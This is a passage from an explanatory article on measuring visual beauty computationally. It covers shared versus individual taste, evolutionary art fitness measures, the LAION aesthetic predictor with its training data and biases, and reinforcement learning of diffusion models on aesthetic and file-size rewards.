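| Faces across the ordinary range | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Men's faces, rated by women | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| The most and least attractive faces | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Noise lowers the correlation further when researchers compare a score with a person's actual ratings. Two people's ratings have only shared taste in common, so if each person's ratings correlate with shared taste at *c*, they correlate with each other at *c*². Hönekopp's raters correlated at about 0.40, so a score that captured shared taste perfectly would have correlated with one person's ratings from a single session at about √0.40, or 0.63.

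An imperfect score has a proportionally lower correlation with individual taste. If it correlates with shared taste at 0.9, its expected correlation with one person's stable liking for abstract art is 0.9 × 0.51, or 0.46. Most published correlations for aesthetic measures, including those for Birkhoff's vases, are with average ratings, so they are higher than the correlations with a typical individual's ratings would be.

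The limit also reduces what people gain from optimization. Under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation, someone who picks the best of 100 abstract paintings using a perfect measure of shared taste can expect a typical viewer to like it about 1.3 standard deviations more than an average painting. Picking by that viewer's own stable taste would raise the gain to 2.5 standard deviations.

A search for high scores also tends to produce images with similar scores. Among Hönekopp's middling faces, shared appeal varied little while private taste varied as much as ever, so private taste accounted for most of the preferences. The same should happen among images with similarly high scores. A score can then work very well for discarding bad images but be nearly useless for predicting which of the rest a person will like best.

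The square root of *s* is a limit for typical people, and some people's tastes are much further from the average. Among 553 people who rated a collection of artworks, Higashi found a continuous spread of preferences between abstract and figurative art, with 28 percent leaning the opposite way from the group as a whole. The average therefore wrongly predicts which of the two these people prefer. But far fewer leaned the opposite way when different people rated the same artworks, so the 28 percent is not a general figure for art.

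A universal score can predict some people's judgments better if it is adjusted toward their private tastes, but it will then predict other people's judgments less well. To improve for everyone, it would have to use information about each viewer, as personalized predictors do.

### Why averages are easier to predict

When *n* people rate an image, the variance that private taste and noise contribute to the average shrinks to 1/*n* of its size for one person. Shared taste does not shrink, so with enough raters the average reflects almost nothing else. If two raters correlate at *r*, the averages of two separate groups of *n* raters should correlate at

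*nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Hönekopp points out that when 80 raters correlate with each other at only 0.10, their average ratings still have a reliability of 0.90. This means that another large group would produce nearly the same averages. He argues that researchers on attractiveness had misread such figures as evidence that people largely agree about faces.

*Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports how closely people agreed about the beauty of a collection of photographs. Across repeated random splits of the raters into two halves, the average ratings from each half correlated at 0.976, while two individuals' ratings correlated at only about 0.40. A predictor could therefore match the averages almost perfectly and still be wrong about much of what each person likes.

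Two images can also have similar average ratings when one leaves most people indifferent and the other divides them. Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024), in *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, found two sets of four images whose average beauty ratings all lay between 3.5 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Most people gave middling ratings to the first set, which showed a bookshop, some reeds, a farm and a house. Ratings of the second set, a bull terrier, some tacos, an abstract painting and a coral reef, tended to be either low or high. A predictor trained on the averages would learn to give the tacos and the reeds nearly the same score. The researchers had searched for such images, so the two sets do not show how common divisive images are.

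### When the image stays the same

People's judgments of an image also depend on things that are not in it. Leder and colleagues randomly assigned the women in their experiment to rate pictures either by their own taste or by what they thought others would like. On a seven-point scale, the second group gave artworks an average of 3.89, compared with 3.18 in the first group, and faces an average of 3.79, compared with 2.97. These are large effects, of 1.18 and 1.61 standard deviations of the differences between raters.

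For faces, the two groups' averages correlated at 0.98, so the difference between them was close to a uniform shift, which does not change which image ranks first. For artworks, they correlated at only 0.64, and noise explains little of the gap because the averages were quite reliable. A score that perfectly predicted which artworks people said they liked would therefore have been much worse at predicting which ones people thought others liked. The form of the answer also matters, since *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* found that people's judgments of faces had more in common when they answered yes or no.

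Differences between groups of viewers can be small. In Hönekopp's second experiment, raters gave faces of their own race an average of 3.5 and faces of other races 3.3, a difference of about a quarter of the standard deviation between faces. A predictor trained mostly on one group's ratings could learn that group's preference and apply it to everyone.

Culture can also change which features people respond to. *A data-driven test for cross-cultural differences in face preferences (2019)* found that Chinese and white British participants used information in faces differently, at least when judging women's attractiveness. *Aesthetic Preferences for Eastern and Western Traditional Visual Art* reports that Chinese and Western viewers differed in how they appreciated the use of perspective in traditional paintings from the two cultures. Yet both groups preferred landscapes to pictures of people.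 The British and Japanese students who rated polygons and designs in 1971 also largely agreed. Culture therefore seems to affect responses to some visual features much more than others.

Expertise has similar effects. According to *Cognitive control and unusual decisions about beauty*, people without art training generally have a clear preference for pictures of recognizable things over abstract ones. Mather, Aleem and colleagues (2023) found in *Social groups and polarization of aesthetic values from symmetry and complexity* that most of their participants belonged to one of two groups with opposite dislikes, but people with more exposure to art were less likely to belong to either. Such comparisons cannot show that exposure changed anyone's taste, because people with unusual taste may seek out more art.

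A title or an artist's name gives viewers information that the picture may not contain. *Enjoying art* lists knowledge, contextual cues and personal memories among the many influences on how people experience art. If a museum attributes a painting to a different artist, visitors may judge it differently, but a score computed from the pixels stays the same. At best, such a score can predict the average judgment across the titles, attributions and viewers that the image is likely to have.

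## Evolving images to satisfy a formula

Evolutionary art, which began around 1990, was the first large attempt to make pictures that raise an aesthetic measure. At first, a person judged the images. *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) described a program that let the user select images from a set and bred variations of them. *Model Proposal for a Constructed Artist* (Machado and Cardoso, 1997) noted that such programs usually showed 10 to 20 images at a time and often needed at least 10 to 40 generations to reach an interesting one. The user therefore had to judge between 100 and 800 images.

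Replacing the user with a formula removed this limit, and by 2006 a program could score 50,000 images in one run. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, have since replaced these programs as image generators.

### One generation

Most of these programs evolved formulas for drawing pictures. Such a formula takes the horizontal and vertical position of a pixel, *x* and *y*, and returns a number, which the program converts into a color. Den Heijer and Eiben (2010), in *Comparing Aesthetic Measures for Evolutionary Art*, started each run with 200 random formulas. One generation then went roughly as follows:

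1. The program draws each formula as an image of 300 by 300 pixels.
2. The aesthetic measure gives each image a score, which researchers in this field call its fitness.
3. The program picks three formulas at random and makes the fittest of them a parent. It repeats this until it has enough parents.
4. In most cases, two parents exchange parts. If sin(*x*) + *y* and *x* × cos(*y*) swap their trigonometric terms, the offspring are cos(*y*) + *y*, which draws horizontal bands, and *x* × sin(*x*), which draws vertical ones.
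5. Occasionally, a mutation replaces part of a formula with a random new part.
6. Further contests among three formulas decide which ones survive into the next generation. The fittest of all always survives.

Evolving images is a stronger search than picking the best of many random ones, because each generation starts from the highest-scoring images of the previous one. It also needs only the measure's scores.

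However, the population can lose its variety. In preliminary tests, den Heijer and Eiben found that it usually shrank to one or two dominant formulas and their near copies, so they stopped each run after ten generations. Even then, the five fittest images in some runs were nearly identical. A similar problem in modern generators is called mode collapse.

### Complex but easy to process

Machado and Cardoso published their measure in 1998. They started from AI researcher Marvin Minsky's remark that familiar styles of furniture save mental work. They reasoned that if saving work were all that mattered, a blank image would be better than any artwork. But people looking at art, unlike people in an office, want to be distracted. Machado and Cardoso therefore looked for pictures that are visually complex and still easy to process. Fractals were their main example, because they contain a lot of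 detail that repeats itself.

The measure is

*M* = image complexity / processing complexity.

Image complexity is high when JPEG compression reproduces the picture badly and still leaves a large file. Processing complexity is measured using fractal compression, which describes parts of a picture as copies of other parts. If ease of processing counts as order, the formula is a new version of Eysenck's product of order and complexity.

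As a predictor, the measure scored higher than typical art students on the Test of Drawing Appreciation, a standard psychological test, according to Ross, Ralph and Zong's *Evolutionary Image Synthesis Using a Model of Aesthetics* (2006). It had mixed results as a target for evolution. Machado recalls in *Expressions, Assemblages and Grammars* (2010) that he and Cardoso were pleased with the grayscale images they evolved with it but could not get color images that satisfied them, so they eventually evolved separate programs to color the grayscale ones.

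Den Heijer and Eiben used the same measure with different drawing functions and a different coloring method. They described their images as simple in structure and slightly biased toward primary colors, with the look of 1960s pop art. They suspected that JPEG compression might favor primary colors.

Simple images are a strange result for a measure that rewards complexity. They may score well because the measure is a ratio, which also rises when its denominator shrinks. A hypothetical rich picture with a complexity of 10 and a processing complexity of 5 scores 2, while a plain one with values of 3 and 1 scores 3.

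### A bell curve of color changes

William Ralph, a mathematician, analyzed hundreds of artworks and found that many paintings share a statistical property, which Ross, Ralph and Zong turned into a fitness score. At each pixel, their program calculates how sharply the color changes and takes the logarithm, because the nervous system responds to stimuli roughly logarithmically. It then compares the distribution of these values across the image with a bell curve that has the same mean and spread. The deviation is

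*D* = 1,000 × Σ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the observed share of values in each narrow range and *qᵢ* is the share that the bell curve predicts. This is 1,000 times the KL divergence between the two distributions, so a perfect fit scores 0. Ralph found good fits in painters such as Cézanne and Seurat, and poor ones in most photographs and graphic design.

Ross and colleagues evolved 1,000 formulas for up to 50 generations. They usually combined the bell-curve score with targets for the mean and spread of the color changes and a comparison to the colors of another picture, such as a Monet seascape. They described many of the results as harmonious and "easy-on-the-eyes," and estimated that about 10 percent were visually interesting when they tuned the settings well. Without the bell-curve score, the images were chaotic or bland and rarely appealing.

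The team also tried evolving images for the bell curve alone, with no target colors. These images had excellent scores but were "inevitably bland and boring." The search produced images with a narrow range of colors, which makes a good fit easier to achieve. The paintings Ralph studied had a bell curve along with composition, subject and a full palette, but the score measured only the bell curve.

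The score didn't simply favor bland images. One bland picture from a run that ignored the score deviated by more than 1,400, compared with 129 for a chaotic one. Ross and colleagues also found some images with unusually poor scores fascinating, and thought these had inherited attractive features from ancestors with better scores.

In another run, the target colors came from the British flag, whose few flat colors make a bell curve hard to achieve. Evolution produced an image with a smoke effect between its red and yellow bands, which improved the fit. Ross and colleagues liked this result and thought conflict between the two scores often produced the most surprising images.

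### Four measures on one system

Den Heijer and Eiben wanted to know how much an evolved image's look depends on the measure. They ran the same program ten times with each of four measures and kept the five fittest images from every run. The measures were the complexity ratio, the bell curve, a fractal measure that peaks at a dimension of 1.35, and the unweighted average of these three. They scored each set of 50 images by all the measures. In this table, higher scores are better, including for the bell curve.

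| Measure used for evolution | Den Heijer and Eiben's description | Complexity ratio | Bell curve | Fractal measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity ratio | Simple but varied, like pop art | 0.096 | 0.246 | 0 |
| Bell curve | Very abstract, like computer-graphics textures | 0.035 | 0.562 | 0 |
| Fractal measure | Often built from well-known fractals | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.136 |
| Average of the three | Similar to the bell-curve images | 0.049 | 0.194 | 0 |

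Den Heijer and Eiben kept everything except the measure the same, so they concluded that each measure produces images in its own style. Their evidence is their own description of nine images they picked by hand from each set of 50. They said in one place that they picked the best images and in another that they picked typical ones. In a stricter test, people who don't know how the images were made would sort them by measure.

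The style also depends on the generator. Machado writes that his program had a "signature," meaning its drawing functions made some kinds of image more likely than others. This would explain why the complexity ratio led to pop art in one program but not in the other.

The bell-curve scores were generally larger than those of the other two measures, so they dominated the average of the three and the look of the images evolved for it. Those images also scored worse on the average (0.081) than images evolved for the bell curve alone (0.199). Ten generations were evidently too few to come near the highest possible score, so a longer search may find images that look quite different.

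The zeros in the last column seem to contradict the published formula for the fractal measure, *M* = max(0, 1 − |1.35 − *d*|), where *d* is the fractal dimension. This formula gives at least 0.35 to any image with a dimension between 1 and 2. But den Heijer and Eiben write that only dimensions between 1.1 and 1.6 score above zero, so their program probably used a narrower peak than the one they printed.

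### Whether anyone else liked the images

The judgments so far all come from the researchers who built the systems. Machado and Cardoso (2002) defended this in *All the Truth About NEvAr*, arguing that when a user guides the evolution, the images should satisfy that user and other people's opinions are secondary. This is a fair point about a tool for artists, but it doesn't apply when a formula replaces the user and is supposed to measure beauty.

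*Evolution of aesthetically pleasing images without human-in-the-loop* (2010) criticized earlier automatic work for its lack of independent validation. In *Modelling the underlying principles of human aesthetic preference in evolutionary art* (2012), Ekárt, Joó and colleagues based an automatic search on people's behavior. They observed nearly 500 sessions in which users evolved images by hand, recorded how several aesthetic measures changed during the sessions, and made the search imitate those changes. The search therefore aimed to follow the path of people's choices, which need not maximize any measure.

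Later ratings of other images give some idea of how well these measures work as targets. McCormack and Cruz Gambardella included a smoother version of the fractal measure, with the same peak at 1.35, in their study of computer-generated collections. It correlated at −0.39 with Lomas's ratings of his own forms and at −0.46 with the other artist's ratings of the line drawings. Choosing images by this score would tend to select ones these artists liked less. McCormack and Cruz Gambardella concluded that complexity measures can help artists sort images roughly but are not good enough to guide evolution without a person.

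*Evolving Art* recounts that Reed returned to Birkhoff's ideas in 2013 and used aesthetic measures to evolve vases. Birkhoff's original vase formula would be hard to use this way because it gives credit for a ratio only when the vase reaches it, so selection cannot favor a mutation that merely brings the vase closer. Staudek's version gives partial credit for near misses, so selection could favor some of these mutations, but neither version predicted people's ratings of vases well.

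### A network trained on one person's choices

Another option was to learn the score from a person. Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem tried this in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images* (1994), nearly thirty years before developers began training image generators on learned rewards. They tested five neural network designs, hoping a network could learn one user's preferences and then guide evolution toward images like those the user had evolved by hand.

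Norton, Heath and Ventura describe the training in *Finding Creativity in an Artificial Artist* (2013). A user first evolved images in the ordinary way, and the images they selected in each generation became the positive examples. The network received every pixel as input. Norton and colleagues report that this had minimal success because there were too many inputs for so few examples. Even a 50-by-50-pixel color image contains 7,500 numbers, far more than the number of images a person can comfortably judge in a session.

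Such a network can fit the user's past choices by picking up accidental patterns in the pixels. Ross and colleagues doubted that Baluja's network had learned any relevant aesthetic principles. According to Machado, Romero and colleagues, Baluja and his coauthors found the images evolved with it disappointing. Poor prediction alone could explain the disappointing results, so they are weak evidence that the search exploited the network's errors.

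Later researchers gave their networks selected features of each image instead of raw pixels. Machado reports that these networks matched human performance on the Design Judgment Test, which measures how people respond to principles of aesthetic order. He and his colleagues also trained networks to distinguish famous artworks from images made by their own program, then evolved images that the networks no longer classified as the program's work. They added these images to the training examples of the program's work and retrained the networks. Norton and colleagues report that Machado's group repeated this process twelve times and that the program's style changed dramatically. Retraining made a trick that had worked against the networks in one round less likely to work in the next.

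### Creative Adversarial Networks

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), introduced in 2014, also train a generator against a critic that keeps learning. The critic learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the critic classifies as real. A generator that succeeds completely only imitates its training data. In 2017 Ahmed Elgammal and colleagues introduced Creative Adversarial Networks (CAN), which modify the method to produce art that departs from existing styles.

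They took their reasoning from Berlyne and Martindale. Martindale argued that audiences get used to a style, so artists have to keep adding novelty to hold their attention. If Berlyne was right that too much arousal is unpleasant, artists should add only a moderate amount of novelty.

Elgammal's team therefore trained the critic on paintings labeled with 25 styles and gave the generator two goals. The critic should accept its image as art but be unable to tell which style it belongs to. The generator fully meets the second goal when the critic gives each style the same probability, 4 percent. This goal is a proxy for novelty, and a confused mixture of old styles could meet it as well as a new style could.

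The team then asked people whether various pictures came from an artist or a computer. Participants attributed 53 percent of the CAN images to an artist, compared with 35 percent of those from an ordinary GAN. The figures for paintings by human artists were 85 percent for Abstract Expressionist works and 41 percent for works from the 2016 Art Basel fair. Participants also rated the CAN images as more intentional, structured, communicative and inspiring than both groups of paintings.

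The comparison with Art Basel is weak evidence that the machine beat contemporary artists, although it attracted attention for seeming to show this. Guessing who made a picture is different from rating its beauty. If people took most of the Art Basel works for computer output, that may only reflect what they expect computer art to look like. The experiment also showed the paintings as small images on a screen, which removed their size, texture and context but took nothing from the generated images. Because people agree so little about abstract art, different paintings or viewers could easily have changed the ranking.

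Another of the team's experiments tested the theory more directly by comparing CAN with a network that had learned the same styles but was not trained to avoid them. When people saw one image from each, they found the CAN image more appealing about 60 percent of the time. If liking follows a bell curve of the same width for both networks, this is an advantage of about a third of a standard deviation.

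## The LAION aesthetic predictor

Baluja's 1994 network had to learn one person's taste from raw pixels and very few examples. By 2021, programmers could start from networks already trained on hundreds of millions of examples to describe pictures, so they needed ratings only for the last step. One widely used predictor of this kind comes from LAION, a non-profit that the German high-school teacher Christoph Schuhmann founded in 2021 to create open datasets and models. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) presented two versions, and the second became the standard.

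### From picture to score

The predictor works in two steps. First, a network called CLIP turns the picture into a list of 768 numbers, its embedding. The predictor then multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant:

score = *b* + *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*₇₆₈*e*₇₆₈.

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, 0.6, 0.8 and 0, and the predictor had weights of 2, −1 and 3 and a constant of 5. The score would be 5 + 1.2 − 0.8 + 0 = 5.4. The program's documentation, *CLIP+MLP Aesthetic Score Predictor*, defines the score as "how much people like on average an image."

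OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pretraining) in 2021. It has one network for pictures and one for captions, and both produce lists of numbers of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned pictures, so that a picture's list would be more similar to its own caption's list than to those of other captions. This requires a picture's list, or embedding, to carry information about what the picture shows, and often about its style. The training used no ratings, but the captions may have contained people's judgments, as Conwell, Graham and colleagues point out in *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (2025). Their example is a caption that mentions "a beautiful sunset."

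The predictor's code stacks several layers of weights with no nonlinear step between them, as the copy in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* shows. A weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum, so the formula above describes the whole predictor.

This has a geometric consequence. If all embeddings have the same length, as is usual with CLIP, the score depends only on the angle θ between the embedding and the list of weights:

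score = *b* + |*w*| cos θ.

The score keeps rising as an embedding turns toward one direction, whether or not people would like any picture that lies there. In December 2021, a programmer posting as RiversHaveWings (2021) had already fitted such a model to ratings of photographs. The resulting direction could be used to make generated pictures, including variants of *The Starry Night*, more "aesthetic."

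### The raters and what they rated

Schuhmann trained the predictor on three sets of ratings. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced where they came from:

| Set | Images | Ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 photographs | 210 | Members of a photography contest website |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) | 146,372 generated images | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
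| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from the web, mostly logos | 1.5 | 18 volunteers |

Schuhmann's figure of 176,000 ratings covers only SAC. AVA adds about 54 million votes, although the predictor learned only from each photograph's average.

According to Schuhmann, the predictor estimates people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" This does not describe AVA well, because its voters judged photographs in themed contests, such as skyscapes, so their scores are relative to other entries on the same theme. Murray and colleagues, who compiled AVA in 2012, found that photographs on unpleasant themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. A predictor that doesn't account for the theme may therefore learn to give frightening pictures lower scores, however good they are. Murray and colleagues also found that the photographs voters disagreed about most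 tended to be unconventional, and averaging the votes discards that disagreement.

The SAC volunteers generated images through a chat bot and rated them. The 50 most active people gave 87 percent of the ratings, and according to the dataset's documentation, their taste leans toward "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric." Most images have a single rating, which reflects a good deal of personal taste and noise. Random errors largely cancel out over so many images, but preferences the volunteers share do not. Chen, Strafforello and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches*, identify education and experience with photography and art as key factors in aesthetic differences. The average rating from photographers and AI enthusiasts may therefore differ from that of another group.

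Schuhmann's own taste also shaped the predictor. Some nonlinear models predicted the ratings slightly better, but he chose the linear one because he preferred how it ranked LAION's images. He weighted the three datasets for a similar reason, as he explained in an unlisted video that Taylor and colleagues found through an old chat message. Checking the rankings was sensible, because a low average error is a poor guide to which of two billion images will rank highest, but Schuhmann was the only person who checked them.

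### Filtering the training data

LAION first used the predictor to select images. Its LAION-5B dataset lists 5.86 billion images from the web with their captions. LAION scored the 2.37 billion that had English captions and published the following subsets, among others:

| Minimum score | Images | Share of the English set |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
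| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

Only about one image in 3,800 scores 6.5 or higher on the predictor's ten-point scale. The first version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator released in 2022, was trained on the images that scored at least 5. The predictor thus influenced what a generator learned to draw before anyone used its score as a reward.

A higher threshold also changes where the images come from. In the 4.5 subset, most of the top sources are online shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts. In the 6.5 subset, Taylor and colleagues found many more images from sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px. The 25 largest sources supply 52 percent of the 6.5 subset, compared with 36 percent of the 4.5 subset.

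### A comparison with Birkhoff's formula

The LAION predictor is a weighted sum of features, as is order, the numerator in Birkhoff's polygon formula. The predictor has no separate term for complexity, which can affect the score only through the features in the embedding.

Birkhoff chose his features and decided how many points each was worth. The LAION predictor uses features that CLIP learned by matching pictures with captions, and its weights come from a fit to ratings, the method that Eysenck had recommended for polygons. Birkhoff checked his results against his own sense of beauty, while the predictor's ratings combine averages of hundreds of contest votes with the opinions of single volunteers.

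Birkhoff deliberately left out whatever an object brings to mind, whereas CLIP's embedding reflects a picture's subject, because captions usually name it. The embedding can therefore pick up associations that many people share, but a score computed from pixels still misses titles, artists' names and viewers' memories. In Caltech's *Computers predict people's tastes in art*, the neuroscientist John O'Doherty suggests that the part of an individual's taste that his team's program missed may relate to a painting's meaning, the person's past experiences and other personal traits.

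Learned features are also harder to interpret. A reader can work out why Birkhoff's formula ranks a square above a star, but can learn very little about a score from 768 weights on unnamed features. *From Concepts to Judgments* (2026) describes a compromise in which a model first estimates named qualities, such as a painting's style or how strongly a photograph emphasizes its main object, and then calculates the score from them.

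### Accuracy on average ratings

Learned networks predict average ratings far better than Birkhoff's formula did. *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration* (Iigaya, Yi and colleagues, 2020) compared a network with something closer to a traditional formula. People rated how much they liked paintings from a set of 1,001 on a four-point scale. Seven people in the laboratory rated every painting, and 1,359 people online each rated about 60.

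The formula was a weighted sum of 13 features. A computer measured nine of them, such as color contrast and the size of the largest segment. Thirteen people with experience of art judged the other four, such as how abstract or concrete each painting was. With weights fitted to the online ratings, the formula did better than chance at predicting how much each of the seven people in the laboratory liked the paintings.

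Iigaya and colleagues then retrained only the last three layers of an object-recognition network on average liking. It too predicted everyone's ratings better than chance. Its internal activity also carried information about the hand-chosen features, which it had not been trained on. Zhang and Kreiman note in *Beauty is in the eye of the machine* that this approach removes the need for people to select features but still depends on human ratings.

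Conwell and colleagues' 2025 study shows how accurate such predictions can be. They tested 180 networks on 900 varied photographs with beauty ratings, and on the faces, landscapes, buildings and artworks from Vessel and colleagues' research on shared taste. They left each network unchanged and predicted each image's average rating from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, which they fitted without that image.

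For the 900 photographs, the object-recognition networks' predictions correlated with average beauty ratings at 0.75 on average. The correlation between a typical person's ratings and the average of everyone else's was also 0.75. For the other collection, the networks' correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.46 for a typical person, and the average network predicted the group's ratings better than any individual rater did.

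In *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues, 2024), several versions of CLIP did better still. They explained 80.5 to 87 percent of the variance in beauty ratings of the same 900 photographs, after excluding variance due to noise in the average ratings. These figures correspond to ordinary correlations of about 0.89 to 0.92, compared with 0.20 for Birkhoff's formula on Hübner and Ufken's vases.

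In the 2025 study, the most accurate version of CLIP was ViT-L/14, the one that LAION uses. But Conwell and colleagues fitted new weights to each collection and reported each network's best layer, which slightly overstates the networks' accuracy. Their results show how much information about beauty CLIP contains. The LAION predictor's weights have been fixed since 2022, so it may do considerably worse on the same pictures.

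Part of the predictor's advantage over the old formulas probably comes from fitting its weights to ratings, since simple image statistics with fitted weights did about as well as a network in Bartho, Thoemmes and Redies's comparison.

Training also matters. In the 2025 study, no network with random connections matched its trained counterpart. Accuracy also rose from the first layers, which respond to simple properties such as edges and colors, to the last, which carry more information about what the picture shows.

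Even so, a short description of the subject is not enough. In the 2024 paper, a program wrote a caption for each photograph. Language models that received only the captions explained 39 to 60 percent of the explainable variance, depending on the programs, while CLIP explained 83 percent. The variance that the language models missed may depend on light, composition and other things that the captions left out.

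The predictions are less accurate for art and for individual people's ratings. In the 2025 study, the object-recognition networks reached an average correlation of 0.88 for faces but only 0.45 for artworks, about which people agree much less. When Conwell and colleagues fitted the weights to one person's beauty ratings at a time, the correlation averaged 0.43 and ranged from −0.08 to 0.67 across people.

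Psychologists and art historians in Leuven built a larger test for art, *LAPIS* (Maerten, Chen and colleagues, 2025). About 24 people rated the aesthetic value of each of its 11,723 artworks. A standard network predicted the average ratings of new artworks well across the whole range. Predicting one person's rating was harder. Models that also received information about the rater, such as age and interest in art, reached a rank correlation of about 0.70 on new artworks when the raters had appeared in the training data, but only 0.28 when the raters were new too. Higashi calculated that 62 percent of the variance in the LAPIS ratings remains after accounting for each artwork's average, and no score that is the same for everyone can predict that part.

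### Pictures unlike the training set

A linear predictor gives every picture a score, even if nobody rated that kind of picture for its training. Conwell and colleagues' 2025 study suggests that such scores are less reliable when the pictures differ from those used in training. Weights fitted to landscapes in one collection predicted the beauty of landscapes in the other with a correlation of 0.45 to 0.47, compared with roughly 0.75 within one collection. Across the different kinds of photograph in the other collection, the average correlation was only 0.31 for weights fitted to landscapes and 0.06 for weights fitted to faces. The network was the same each time, so its features alone do not ensure that a predictor works on other kinds of picture.

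Some kinds of picture are similar enough that a score fitted to one can predict liking for another. Iigaya and colleagues found that weights fitted to photographs also predicted liking for paintings, and that weights fitted to paintings predicted liking for photographs, though less well. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* reports that models fitted to one film predicted how appealing people found another.

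The LAION predictor's ratings came from photographs, AI-generated images and logos, so paintings and museum objects are a demanding test for it.

### What the predictor favors

Taylor and colleagues used the predictor to score 81,444 artworks from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art. Some of the highest and lowest results were:

| Artworks | Median score | Share scoring at least 6.5 |
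|---|---|---|
| Édouard Cortès | 7.09 | 97% |
| Antoine Blanchard | 6.94 | 99% |
| All cityscapes | 5.97 | 12% |
| All portraits | 5.90 | 5% |
| All landscapes | 5.87 | 4% |
| Pablo Picasso | 5.51 | 0.1% |
| Salvador Dalí | 5.17 | 0% |
| All abstract paintings | 4.94 | 0% |

Cortès and Blanchard painted realistic city scenes and are far less influential than Picasso or Dalí. A threshold turns moderate differences in score into very large differences in how many works pass. The median scores for portraits and abstract paintings are less than one point apart, but 40 percent of the portraits score at least 6, while none of the 4,968 abstract paintings do.

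Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor may score realistic pictures highly because its training data includes many photographs, and that it would be better described as a measure of photorealism. That description seems too narrow, because Impressionist paintings have a slightly higher median score than Realist ones (5.89 against 5.87). The predictor seems to favor recognizable scenes and people more generally.

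This preference may reflect average taste accurately. The LAPIS raters also gave the four abstract styles the lowest median ratings and tended to rate landscapes and cityscapes higher. But in Iigaya and colleagues' online sample, 15 percent of people belonged to a group that preferred abstract art and fields of color. In LAPIS, people with less interest in art consistently rated abstract works lower, while the difference was less apparent among people with more interest. A filter based on average taste can remove nearly everything that such a minority likes best.

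The audit also covered 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored at least 6.5, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, most of them by Hokusai and Hiroshige. None came from the departments that cover Egyptian, Islamic, ancient West Asian, or Greek and Roman art, or the art of Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor's scores reflect Western taste.

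But the museum's departments also hold different kinds of objects. European sculpture and decorative arts has a median of 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas, and only one of the European department's 37,709 images scores at least 6.5. Much of the gap may therefore come from low scores for photographs of three-dimensional objects, as Taylor and colleagues partly acknowledge. Separating the effect of culture from that of object type would require comparing similar objects from different cultures. Whatever the cause, a dataset filtered at 6.5 would contain none of the African art in this collection.

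Taylor and colleagues counted words in the captions of LAION's own images. Captions that mention women are more common in the 6.5 subset than expected by chance, and those that mention men or LGBTQ+ people are less common. Christians, Hindus and Buddhists are also mentioned more often than expected, and Jews and Muslims less often. Some of the counts are very small. Only 20 captions mention lesbians, compared with 15,706 that mention women.

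Taylor and colleagues see the result for women as a continuation of the male gaze in Western art. But the images whose captions mention women may also differ in other ways, such as including more professional portraits. Counting the images that pass the filter doesn't show whether the predictor would score a portrait of a woman above a similar one of a man.

### Use in 2026

Schuhmann had asked for volunteers to improve the predictor, but by January 2026 LAION had not released a successor. Common software still includes the 2022 version. It is part of NVIDIA's toolkit for preparing training data (*image.classifiers.aesthetic*), and IQA-PyTorch offers it as a measure of image quality. Some researchers measure how good a generator is by the share of its images that score above 6.5. Ma and colleagues also used it as the aesthetic predictor in their 2025 selection experiment.

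It is harder to tell how much commercial generators still depend on the LAION predictor, because companies have become more secretive about their training data. Stability AI mentions "filtered publicly available data" in its description of its 2024 model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but doesn't name the filter. Preference reward models are now an alternative to the predictor for training and comparing generators. They are trained on people's choices between images and usually also take the prompt into account.

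## One training method, three rewards

A score can be used to train a generator as well as to filter its training data. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues used the LAION score as a reward for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also trained the same model, with the same algorithm, on two simpler rewards. One increased as an image's JPEG file got smaller, and the other as it got larger. This is close to a controlled comparison of how different measures affect a generator.

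The file-size rewards resemble the old compression measures of beauty, but Black and colleagues chose them for practical reasons. A program can easily measure file size, but a user can't ask for it in a prompt because captions rarely mention it. All the images were 512 by 512 pixels, so only their content affected the file size. The prompts named 398 kinds of animals for the file-size rewards and 45 common ones for the LAION score, so the comparison is not fully controlled.

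### Training on a chain of decisions

In these experiments, the diffusion model turned random noise into a picture in 50 steps. At each step, the network receives the current noisy image, the prompt and the step number, and predicts a slightly cleaner image. The program then adds a little fresh noise, so the same starting point can lead to different pictures. Stable Diffusion does this in a compressed representation, which it converts to pixels at the end. The network was originally trained to remove noise from real images, which taught it to imitate those images whether or not people liked them.

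Black and colleagues treated the 50 steps as a chain of decisions, with one reward at the end. A round of training went as follows:

1. The model generates 256 images, and the program saves every intermediate step.
2. The reward function scores the finished images.
3. The program compares each score with the usual scores for that prompt, by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Scores of 5, 6, 6 and 7 become about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4.
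4. The program adjusts the model so that the steps leading to above-average images become more likely, and those leading to below-average images less likely.
5. The adjusted model generates the next 256 images.

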